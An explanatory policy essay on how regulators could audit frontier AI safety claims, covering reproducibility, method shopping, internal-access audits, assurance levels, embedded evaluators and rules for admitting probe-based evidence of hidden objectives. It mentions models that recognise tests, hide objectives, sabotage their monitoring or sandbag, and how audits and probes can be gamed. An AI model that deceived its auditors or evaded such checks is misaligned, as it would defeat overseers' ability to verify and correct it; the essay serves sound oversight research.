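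Anyone with the prompts, the scoring rules and access to the model can rerun a behavioral test, so these tests should be the easiest evidence to reproduce, but developers often publish only the result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) rates the reproducibility of capability benchmarks as moderate, of safety test scores as low, and of red-teaming summaries as minimal. These ratings are the paper's own judgments, based partly on an index of company transparency. A developer may report that outside red-teamers found no weapons uplift above a threshold, but it almost never publishes the protocol or the reason for choosing that threshold.

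Selected reviewers can reproduce a result even if the public cannot. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By default, researchers would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would review the material. If even that were impossible, the researchers could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A regulator could apply the same tiers to an internal audit, so a developer would not have to publish its model's activations for the audit to count.

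Error rates are somewhat better known for behavioral tests than for newer safety evidence, because OpenAI has compared its forecasts of common misbehavior with what happened after release. For hidden objectives, testers and internal auditors both have only the results of auditing games to go on. Nobody has the comparable figure for propensity arguments, which would be how often reviewers accepted one that later proved wrong.

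Publishing a test makes it easier to reproduce but also easier to optimize for. A developer can train on the questions, deliberately or because they appeared in text it collected from the internet. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the transparency index's finding that no major developer adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and its tests. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's behavior on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators can reduce both problems by keeping some questions private and sharing them with a second evaluator.

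Audits of a model's internals have the same weakness, because developers can train those internals to look sound. An audit is more credible if the developer did not use the auditor's method during training and did not know which method the auditor would choose.

### The burden of proof

Whether evidence can count against a claim depends partly on what the reader presumes before seeing it. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let $f$ be the system and $g(f)$ the amount by which it exceeds some limit, so that it complies if $g(f) \le 0$. An auditor who presumes compliance starts from

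$$H_0: g(f) \le 0, \qquad H_1: g(f) > 0,$$

and accepts $H_0$ unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. An auditor can also swap the two hypotheses and presume a violation until the evidence rules it out.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. The city's rules call for enough data to reach statistical significance but do not specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or violation. Suppose the limit is a difference of 5 percentage points between the selection rates for men and women, and the software really selects 50% of men and 40% of women. With 40 applicants of each sex, the measured difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so an auditor who presumed compliance would probably find no violation. With 4,000 of each, the standard error is about 1 point, and the violation would be clear.

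If the auditor presumes there is no violation, an employer with biased software does better by supplying little data. Presuming a violation would instead require the employer to supply enough data to disprove it.

If a regulator presumes that a model has no hidden objective, the developer has a similar incentive to refuse access to the model's internals, such as its activations, because refusing preserves the presumption. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as is established practice in financial auditing. Presuming a violation in every case would be much harsher. Every capable model would fail, because no current method can show convincingly that such a model has no hidden objective.

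### Method shopping

A developer can also try several methods and submit whichever gives the best result. Suppose there are ten ways to look for a hidden objective, each has a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one clears an unsafe model is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A developer that can choose its method after seeing the results could get a clean report for about 89% of unsafe models, even though each method catches 80% of them.

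A clean report is almost worthless if the developer can choose which result to report. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and each method clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the developer must name one method beforehand and the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2.4%. If the developer picks the best of ten independent results, the chance falls only to about 9%, because nearly every model, safe or unsafe, gets at least one clean result.

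Using ten methods is a good idea if the developer has to report all of them. On average, an unsafe model would pass two of them and a safe model would pass nine. Requiring a model to pass all ten would be too strict, since 65% of safe models would fail. Requiring at least six passes would clear more than 99% of safe models and fewer than 1% of unsafe ones.

Real methods share weaknesses, so their errors would not be independent. If all ten erred on exactly the same models, a developer would gain nothing by picking the most favorable one, and its chance of getting an unsafe model cleared would stay at 20%. The six-of-ten rule would also lose its advantage, because ten methods would catch no more unsafe models than one.

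Auditors have to fix the methods, model version, thresholds and required number of clean results in advance to prevent shopping for favorable results. They can deposit the plan with a regulator without showing it to the developer, which makes the methods harder to optimize for. If a better method appears later, they can add it and report the original results alongside the new ones.

The same precautions apply to behavioral tests, where a developer can vary the prompts, the grading program or the checkpoint until it gets a good score. It can also look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

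### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because a tester who sees only outputs cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

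Auditors with access to a model's weights can also search for failures more efficiently. They can compute gradients, which indicate how changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model misbehave. These inputs often look like gibberish, so a black-box tester might never think of them. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then tried the attacks on the closed ones.

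Casper and colleagues also think internal access can provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a classifier trained on a model's activations could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence than sample conversations that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. However, a capable model probably represents something so basic, so auditors would rarely find such evidence.

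Cen and Alur reply that every audit should have at least black-box access, and that the evidence this access provides "can be definitively attributed to the AI system". They add that black-box tests are cheaper, protect trade secrets, and still work when a developer changes a model's architecture.

Cen and Alur's point about attribution counts mainly against relying on training records alone, and less against internal audits. They compare the trained model with its training data, its training procedure and its architecture without the weights, none of which fully determines how the model behaves. Weights and activations, like outputs, are part of the trained model, and Cen and Alur describe access to the weights as strictly stronger than black-box access.

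Outputs are easier to interpret than internal features, because auditors can more easily agree on whether a model wrote a working exploit than on what an active feature means.

Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is not always enough, because it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or practices. They cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in one of the formulas that ranked posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who had read the formula might have questioned it earlier.

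Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much a test reveals about ordinary use. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is reasonable for software that scores job applications, which cannot act differently during an audit, but it is not true of a model that recognises tests. Cen and Alur also want standard audits that work on many systems, so they would add access only when a particular hypothesis test requires it. Casper and colleagues would give auditors deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny, partly because auditors may not know in advance what to look for.

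Konrad and colleagues address a different decision, which is whether anyone may deploy a system. They accept internal evidence as one of four sources, alongside behavioral evaluation, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. They reject the further demand that internal evidence settle the decision, which they call the "open-box fallacy." Casper and colleagues do not make that demand. An auditor could have full access to a medical model, find nothing wrong with its internals, and still advise a hospital not to use it because nobody would monitor the results.

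Konrad and colleagues propose authorizing AI models for particular uses rather than in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, consultants using AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. Each use would need a defined domain, independent checks on the outputs, monitoring, an accountable party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A use that failed any one of these requirements would not be authorized, however well the system did on the others.

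They accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and call it necessary wherever it is "the uniquely reliable signal". But none of their six requirements calls for inspecting a model's internals. A programming agent with access to a company's servers could satisfy all six without an internal audit. If inspection is the only reliable signal in such a case, their argument implies a seventh requirement, that the model be inspected internally.

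Their preferred safeguards are often missing too. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices authorized by American regulators, in which only 62 had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release. So a regulator can't assume that monitoring after release will make up for what auditors missed.

All three papers would support similar audits for many products. They differ when behavioral tests cannot settle a claim and internal methods are still unreliable. In that case, Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access, Cen and Alur would first ask what the test requires, and Konrad and colleagues would limit the system to uses where people can check its outputs and withdraw it.

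### Checking a model without taking its weights

Casper and colleagues describe several ways for auditors to get deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

An auditor can send instructions through an interface, for example to apply a probe to 1,000 conversations, and receive only the scores. Alternatively, the auditor can develop tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the developer to run on the real model. Designing a safe interface is difficult because some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

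A secure enclave is a part of a computer, isolated by the hardware, where an auditor's test can run on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. Because the developer cannot see the test, it cannot easily optimize the model for it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems that were not in production.

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices on monitored devices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site auditors can follow up an odd result immediately, so working on-site suits interpretability work better than sending requests through a fixed interface. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" used in company mergers, a group that may read confidential documents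 but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Contracts and professional penalties can discourage leaks further. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

### Four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one. The readiness column gives their estimates at the time.

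| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Achievable in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; safety cases; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
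| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all systems; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as highly uncertain, but even the largest is small for a company that trains frontier models.

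At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would trust most of the company's statements and could miss abilities that are hard to elicit. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether the company had followed its release procedure. This could expose selective reporting, but probably not a sustained effort to hide a training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues link AAL-4 to arms control, because governments might need that much confidence to verify a US-China agreement.

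The levels mostly measure how well an audit guards against mistakes and deception by the company, which is a separate problem from deception by the model. An AAL-3 auditor might be unable to say what a high probe score means, even with complete access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques could remain at that level. An audit report should therefore state the error rates of its methods as well as its assurance level.

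### What has come of the September 2026 pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

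METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows some of what outside reviewers can do with confidential material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, as well as a draft of an internal review. They also got answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to mark where their conclusions rely on non-public evidence. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can't repeat this work without the same access, but they can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

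Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangement would also fall short of AAL-3, which requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

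The right to publish was contentious. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

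One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Having employees observe could discourage staff from speaking freely. The limit on working at two companies would make it harder to staff evaluations, because few people are qualified to do them, and harder for any evaluator to compare companies.

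CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for talking.

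On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early discussions with several other organisations.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed in November. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 in length and access to training data, but it covers only subversion by models, while an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes safety decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the restrictions give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

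Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Goodfire's interpretability researchers may well have that influence at OpenAI, because they will analyze model internals to help monitor and debug training. But their main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but outsiders can check them only if it includes enough detail about its methods and their error rates.

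## How rules could admit new kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer has audited its model's internals for a hidden objective, found nothing, and wants the regulator to accept the result as evidence. Lawmakers could allow this in at least five ways. They could let the audit replace a test listed in the rules, or approve the method in advance for one specific use. They could let the audit raise concern about the model but never reduce it, or accept the audit without using it against the developer. They could also require the developer to prove a claim and let it choose the method. In each case, how much credit the audit deserves depends on how often it is wrong.

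### What a clean audit is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A regulator thinks 2% of models like this one have a hidden objective. The audit flags 80% of the models that have one (its detection rate) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 such models, 20 would have a hidden objective, and the audit would flag 16 of them and clear 4. It would also flag 49 of the 980 innocent models and clear 931. The chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is therefore

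$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{4}{4+931} \approx 0.4\%,$$

and the chance for a flagged model is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{16}{16+49} \approx 25\%.$$

A clean audit reduces the risk to about a fifth of what it was. A flag is a serious warning, although about three in four flagged models would be false positives.

If the detection rate is really 40%, a clean audit leaves a risk of about 1.3%, three times what the regulator thinks it is accepting. The audit report would not reveal this error, so someone has to measure the detection rate separately by planting hidden objectives in other models and counting how many the auditors find.

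To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 80%, the auditors need at least 14 planted cases, and the method must catch all of them. A method that catches exactly 80% of hidden objectives would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time ($0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$), but it would catch 13 out of 13 5.5% of the time, which is just too often. Even a method that catches 95% would miss at least one of the 14 about half the time. If the rules allowed one miss, the auditors would need 22 cases.

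The false-alarm rate has to be tested separately, on models with no planted objective. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 such models without a single false alarm, which brings the minimum for testing both rates to 73 models. These models would have to differ enough to count as independent cases, and the result would still apply only to objectives that resemble the planted ones.

### Equivalence clauses

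An equivalence clause lets a developer meet a rule's objective by means the rule doesn't list. The safety chapter of the EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, contains a weak and a strong version of this idea.

Recital 6 is the weak version. If a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient means, signatories recognise that its innovation advances the state of the art and deserves "consideration for wider adoption". The recital can guide interpretation, but it does not exempt the developer from anything the Code requires. It also mentions only more efficient alternatives, so read literally, it would not help a developer whose internal audit was better than a benchmark but cost more.

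Measure 6.2, on security, is much stronger. A signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently. It does not need permission first, but Measure 7.3 requires it to justify the substitution in its Model Report.

A similar clause for evaluations could read:

> A Signatory may replace an evaluation or capability criterion in this Chapter with another method that achieves the same stated objective at least as reliably. The Signatory will explain in its Model Report how the method does so and give the measured error rates of both methods.

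The developer would decide first, and the AI Office could challenge that decision after reading the report. The clause would change little in Measure 3.2, which already leaves the choice of evaluation methods open. It would matter more for the benchmark scores that exempt a model from some duties and for the capability tiers on the four risks the Code names, because the Code allows no substitute for either.

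Equivalence is easier to judge in security because the Code requires each signatory to name the kinds of attackers it is defending against, and each listed measure has an objective. Benchmarks often have no comparable objective. Drafters would have to write one, such as "detect at least 80% of models that would sabotage their own oversight", and would need to know whether the existing benchmark achieves it. If nobody has measured that, a developer can't show that its audit is as good as the benchmark, and an official could reasonably accept almost any audit or reject them all.

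Even good measurements may not settle whether two methods are equivalent. Suppose a behavioral test catches 60% of dangerous models and falsely flags 2% of safe ones, while an internal audit catches 80% and falsely flags 10%. Whether the audit counts as equivalent depends on how the regulator weighs missed dangerous models against false alarms. If the methods' errors are independent, flagging every model that fails either one would catch 92% of dangerous models but also flag about 12% of safe ones. Using the audit alone would catch only 80% of dangerous models. An equivalence clause therefore makes most sense when the old test adds little to the new method.

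### Qualifying a method for one use

Qualification is a regulator's finding that a method is reliable enough for one stated use. The FDA, the American drug regulator, qualifies drug development tools, including biomarkers (measurable signs of what is happening in the body) and clinical outcome assessments (such as questionnaires about patients' symptoms).

The FDA began qualifying biomarkers in 2007, and Congress formalised the process in 2016. An applicant first submits a letter of intent that proposes the tool and its "context of use". If the FDA accepts the letter, the applicant submits a plan for validating the tool and then the full evidence. Under the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, Food and Drugs*, the decision depends on "scientific merit", and anyone may then use a qualified tool in its approved context. According to govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government can change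 or withdraw a qualification, including when new information calls its basis into question.

An AI rule could borrow much of this:

> The AI Office may qualify a method for one stated use if evidence, including measured error rates, shows the method is reliable enough for that use. Any developer may then rely on it for that use. The Office may modify or withdraw the qualification if new information puts its basis in doubt.

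The AI Office would decide, probably with advice from the independent scientific panel that already supports it. It might qualify a probe for selecting transcripts for human review where a programming agent may have lied about its test results. Using the same probe to argue that a model has no hidden objective would be a different use and would need much stronger evidence. Qualifying methods for narrow uses lets a regulator accept a method for what it does well without endorsing every claim its supporters make.

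The American program's record is discouraging, however. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, counted 61 biomarker projects that the FDA had accepted by July 2025. The FDA had qualified only eight, all reviewed under the process that preceded the 2016 law. About half the projects had not got past the letter of intent. The FDA aims to review a letter within three months, but the median review took six months. The median was 13.4 months for projects submitted after the agency issued its final guidance in 2020. Applicants also contributed to the delay, taking a median of 32 months to write a validation plan. The FDA has qualified one more biomarker since the count, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Data-Driven Insights*.

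Drug companies have made little use of the tools the FDA has qualified. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) examined one type of tool, clinical outcome assessments. The FDA had qualified seven of the 86 on its list, after an average of six years. Only three of the seven had contributed to the FDA's assessment of a medicine, and none had served as the primary measure of whether a drug worked. The FDA had qualified all seven only for exploratory use.

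Qualification seems to have mattered less than one might expect for two of the questionnaires. The FDA had used the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, for heart patients, in reviews since 2003 but did not qualify it until 2020. The agency qualified EXACT, a questionnaire for people with chronic lung disease, in 2014. Yang and colleagues found three drugs whose developers later used EXACT in trials, and the labels of all three reported results from another questionnaire that the FDA had never qualified.

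Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) gives several reasons for the low uptake. Qualification is all or nothing, so a partly validated biomarker gets no formal recognition. Companies are unsure whether the officials who review individual drugs will rely on a qualified biomarker. The applicant pays for the evidence, but competitors can use the result. A company can often get a biomarker accepted more quickly for its own drug alone. Several drug companies, which would benefit from an easier process, helped write the paper, but the uptake figures come from the FDA's public records.

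At that speed, qualification would be almost useless for AI. A method that entered a six-year process when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still be in it. AI methods are also harder to reuse than biomarkers, because human biology changes little from one drug trial to the next, while a probe trained on one model's activations generally has to be retrained for another model.

A white paper from Friends of Cancer Research suggests that when the technology for measuring a biomarker changes, the applicant should have to show that the new instrument measures it accurately, but not prove again that the biomarker is clinically meaningful. An AI regulator could similarly qualify a procedure for building and checking a probe, and each developer would then show that its own probe passed the checks. The white paper also recommends tiers of qualification, which would let a regulator rely more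 on a method as evidence for it accumulates. A probe might qualify first as a way to choose transcripts, later as supporting evidence, and only after a long record as a replacement for a test.

The AI Office would also have to decide what to check. Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders support different kinds of claims. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating them, but still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems. If the office qualified a method early, it could give official status to poor criteria.

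Even a sound qualification may not hold for a new kind of model. Suppose the Office tested a procedure on models that write out most of their reasoning, and a developer builds one that reasons mainly in its activations. The procedure and the stated use are the same, and nobody has seen the method fail, but the old error rates may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should expire automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. Qualifications could likewise lapse until someone repeated the planted cases on the new kind of model. But if every release required this, developers would lose most of the time that qualification was supposed to save.

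### Evidence that can only raise concern

A more cautious regulator could listen to an unproven method's warnings and ignore its reassurances. An add-only rule would do this:

> A developer will report any result from an unqualified method that materially raises its estimate of a systemic risk. It may not use such a method to lower the estimate or to replace a required evaluation.

The Code already treats some lighter evaluations in a similar way. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run them at chosen points during development, and they do not have to meet the usual quality standards. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, but signatories must still complete the full assessment before release even if the results are good.

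One reason to treat warnings and reassurances differently is statistical. In the earlier example, a flag multiplied the odds of a hidden objective by 16, while a clean result divided them by less than 5. If the detection rate is really 40%, a flag still raises the probability from 2% to about 14%, but a clean result hardly changes it. Warnings therefore remain useful even if developers have overestimated how much their method catches. Their usefulness does depend on the false-alarm rate; if that rate is 20% instead of 5%, and the detection rate is the original 80%, a flag raises the probability only to about 7.5%.

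The rule also makes the regulator overestimate the risk on average. A flag can only count as evidence for a hidden objective if its absence counts, at least slightly, as evidence against one. In the original example, the audit flags 6.5% of models. A regulator that raised its estimate to 25% for those models and left it at 2% for the rest would estimate about 3.5% on average, when the true figure is 2%. The regulator might accept this overestimate as a safety margin while the method is new.

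The incentives are a bigger problem. Under an add-only rule, a developer that runs the audit voluntarily has a 6.5% chance of a flag, probably a false one, and cannot earn any credit. Its lawyers may well advise against running it, so the rule could discourage developers from producing the evidence it was meant to admit. Requiring the audit would solve this, but the regulator would have to be confident that the method was worth the expense.

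The developer would first judge whether a result was "material", though a rule could limit its discretion by setting the threshold in advance. The AI Office would decide whether later work had dealt with the concern. This could be difficult if the only good explanation for a flag came from another unqualified method. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, for example, double negatives set off deception probes. If a developer used activation patching to prove that double negatives had caused a flag, the patching would also be unqualified, so under a strict reading the developer could never clear its model. A sensible exception would let unqualified evidence cancel an unqualified flag and return the estimate to 2%, but no lower.

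### Submission without prejudice

Regulators can't learn much about a method if developers show them only its successes. A rule on submission without prejudice would let developers share exploratory work more safely:

> The AI Office will not treat an exploratory result submitted under this Article as an admission of wrongdoing, and will not base a fine on the submission. The developer must still act on any serious risk that the result reveals.

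Recital 10 of the Code offers a limited precedent for safe harbors, stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Measure 3.5 also bars signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators for testing a released model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential user data. Brundage and colleagues want similar safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, available only to those who follow established best practice.

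American drug regulation suggests what regulators lose without such a rule. Friends of Cancer Research writes that nobody systematically keeps or reuses the findings from failed or withdrawn biomarker submissions, so later applicants may have to investigate the same questions again. Researchers also sometimes blame a biomarker for a disappointing trial when the problem was the choice of patients or a poor laboratory test. If five AI companies each abandoned a deception probe for the same reason, the AI Office could warn a sixth company only if the first five had reported that reason.

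The FDA also discusses new methods less formally at its Critical Path Innovation Meetings, where researchers can talk about a biomarker without asking the agency to approve anything. The AI Office could probably begin with similar meetings, but a promise about fines would need a firmer legal basis. Developers would have more reason to trust either arrangement if the results went to a research team and enforcement staff did not routinely see them.

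But suppose a developer submits an "exploratory" audit a week before a release, with strong signs that the model sabotages its own monitoring. If the Office can do nothing, the rule lets the developer release a dangerous product. If the Office fines the developer for what it submitted, other developers will stop sharing results.

A workable compromise is to protect the submission but not the facts in it, so the Office could still use its existing powers to evaluate the model itself, and the Code's ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risks would still apply. Developers would have to register exploratory studies before running them, so that they could not protect a bad result from a mandatory test by relabeling it as exploratory. Some would still hesitate to submit anything that might prompt an investigation. Complete immunity would bring in more results, but it would be too dangerous.

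### A duty to prove the claim

Lawmakers could also avoid choosing between methods by requiring a safety case:

> Before releasing a model, the developer will demonstrate that the model is acceptably safe for its stated uses. The developer will state its claims, evidence, known error rates and the results that would defeat each claim. This Article does not require any particular method or treat any single method as sufficient.

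Measure 7.2 of the Code, which requires a developer to justify releasing its model, is already close to this. Error rates would fit under Measure 4.1, which requires developers to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments. The Code's examples of such uncertainty include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose auditors had missed half of the planted objectives would need a larger margin than one whose auditors had missed a tenth.

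The regulator would have to judge every argument on its merits, which takes a lot of expert time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro took roughly 78 working days in total. If 15 companies each submitted two comparable cases a year, reviewing them as closely would take about 2,340 days, or the full-time work of 11 experts. The EU can afford that, but finding 11 people who understand both interpretability and safety arguments could be difficult.

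Accredited private auditors could do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The regulator would then have fewer arguments to examine in full, but would still need enough expertise to notice when the auditors were too lenient.

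Requiring developers to prove a claim causes problems when nobody can prove it. If a law required them to show that a model has no hidden objective, a strict regulator would have to reject every highly capable model, while a lenient one would accept weak arguments and gradually make them the standard.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that legal texts separate claims that tests can support, such as limits on bias, from claims that a model lacks a hidden property. The texts would also state what behavioral tests can't establish. If researchers fail to make internal evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims that developers must prove. They acknowledge that many existing rules may deliberately require good procedures instead of proof, as regulators in other fields do where complete verification is impossible.

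A developer could also make a "control" safety case, arguing that restrictions and monitoring would keep harm within acceptable limits even if the model had a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a useful addition to internal evidence but not a substitute, because the conclusion holds only while the restrictions do. A control case may be enough for a programming agent used inside one company, but it is much less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't enforce restrictions on other people's computers.

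### A pilot for internal evidence

Most of these designs would work better with reliable error rates and some experience of checking internal evidence from outside. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that could provide part of this. It would extend the agreements under which evaluators such as METR already test models before release, and it has six parts:

1. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which the verifier can check on examples the developer has not seen. For instance, the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
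2. It supplies three lines of internal evidence along with the usual refusal rates. A probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the behavior. Activation patching identifies parts of the model that the behavior depends on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the relevant internal structure emerged during that training.
3. Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum results. The probe's AUROC must be at least 0.95, disabling the identified parts must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The developer and the verifier can agree on stricter floors but not on looser ones.
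4. The verifier reproduces each result with the developer's published code inside a secure enclave, so the weights and training data stay sealed.
5. Both sides fix the amount of computing in advance, for example the equivalent of one day on an Nvidia H100 chip. This prevents costs from growing and stops the verifier from searching until something looks bad.
6. The verifier publishes a report whether it reproduced all, some or none of the evidence.

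The last part would be especially useful, because regulators currently see few failed attempts. If ten developers tried the protocol, and the probe results held up in nine cases but the patching results in only three, the AI Office would know to consider qualifying probes first.

#### Limits at frontier scale

Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments can run in secure enclaves today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They do not yet consider full patching practical for frontier models with 405 billion or more, because running models of that size in enclaves adds prohibitive overhead. The before-and-after comparison also requires the base model from before safety training, which companies may refuse to share for competitive reasons. The pilot might therefore lack one or two of its three lines of evidence for the largest models.

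The computing budget is also small. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, so they don't fit on one standard H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A verifier could instead use the budget to run eight chips for three hours. That may be enough to apply an existing probe to many prompts, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

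Seth and Sankarapu suggest, as a goal for 2028, that a developer's submission under Article 55 could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit. The certificate would give the probe's score, the size of the patching effect and a digital fingerprint of the enclave. A reader could confirm which computation produced the numbers but would still have to interpret them.

#### Would it standardise another weak proxy?

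Seth and Sankarapu consider the most serious objection to their proposal to be that the numbers might mean very little. A verifier might perfectly reproduce a probe that detects something unrelated to safety. If regulators then accepted the certificate as proof, they would have replaced one kind of fragile evidence with another that looked more scientific. A developer could also train a model to have tidy internal structures that pass the checks but do not control its behavior in real use.

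The three lines of evidence are supposed to reduce this danger because each can expose a weakness in the others. Suppose each would wrongly support a false claim 20% of the time. All three would do so only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they always failed on the same models. The pilot's evidence probably falls between these two cases, since the same developer would choose the examples, write the code and train the model for all three.

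The proposed floors are also weaker than they look. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a high score doesn't guarantee good detection at the threshold a regulator would use. The falsification probe in AgentDecept would have cleared the 0.95 AUROC floor, yet it missed most deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate. That floor also draws on research into deception, although the pilot's example is about refusing dangerous requests. The before-and-after difference only has to be positive, so a tiny change would pass.

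The pilot also wouldn't directly test the claims that most worry the people who proposed it, because it excludes any claim that the verifier can't decide by checking a set of examples. That excludes "The model has no hidden objective." The pilot could test "The model refuses to help with biological weapons," but behavioral tests can already provide a lot of evidence about that. Success would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence under controlled conditions, which would be valuable, but it wouldn't establish that the same methods can rule out a hidden objective.

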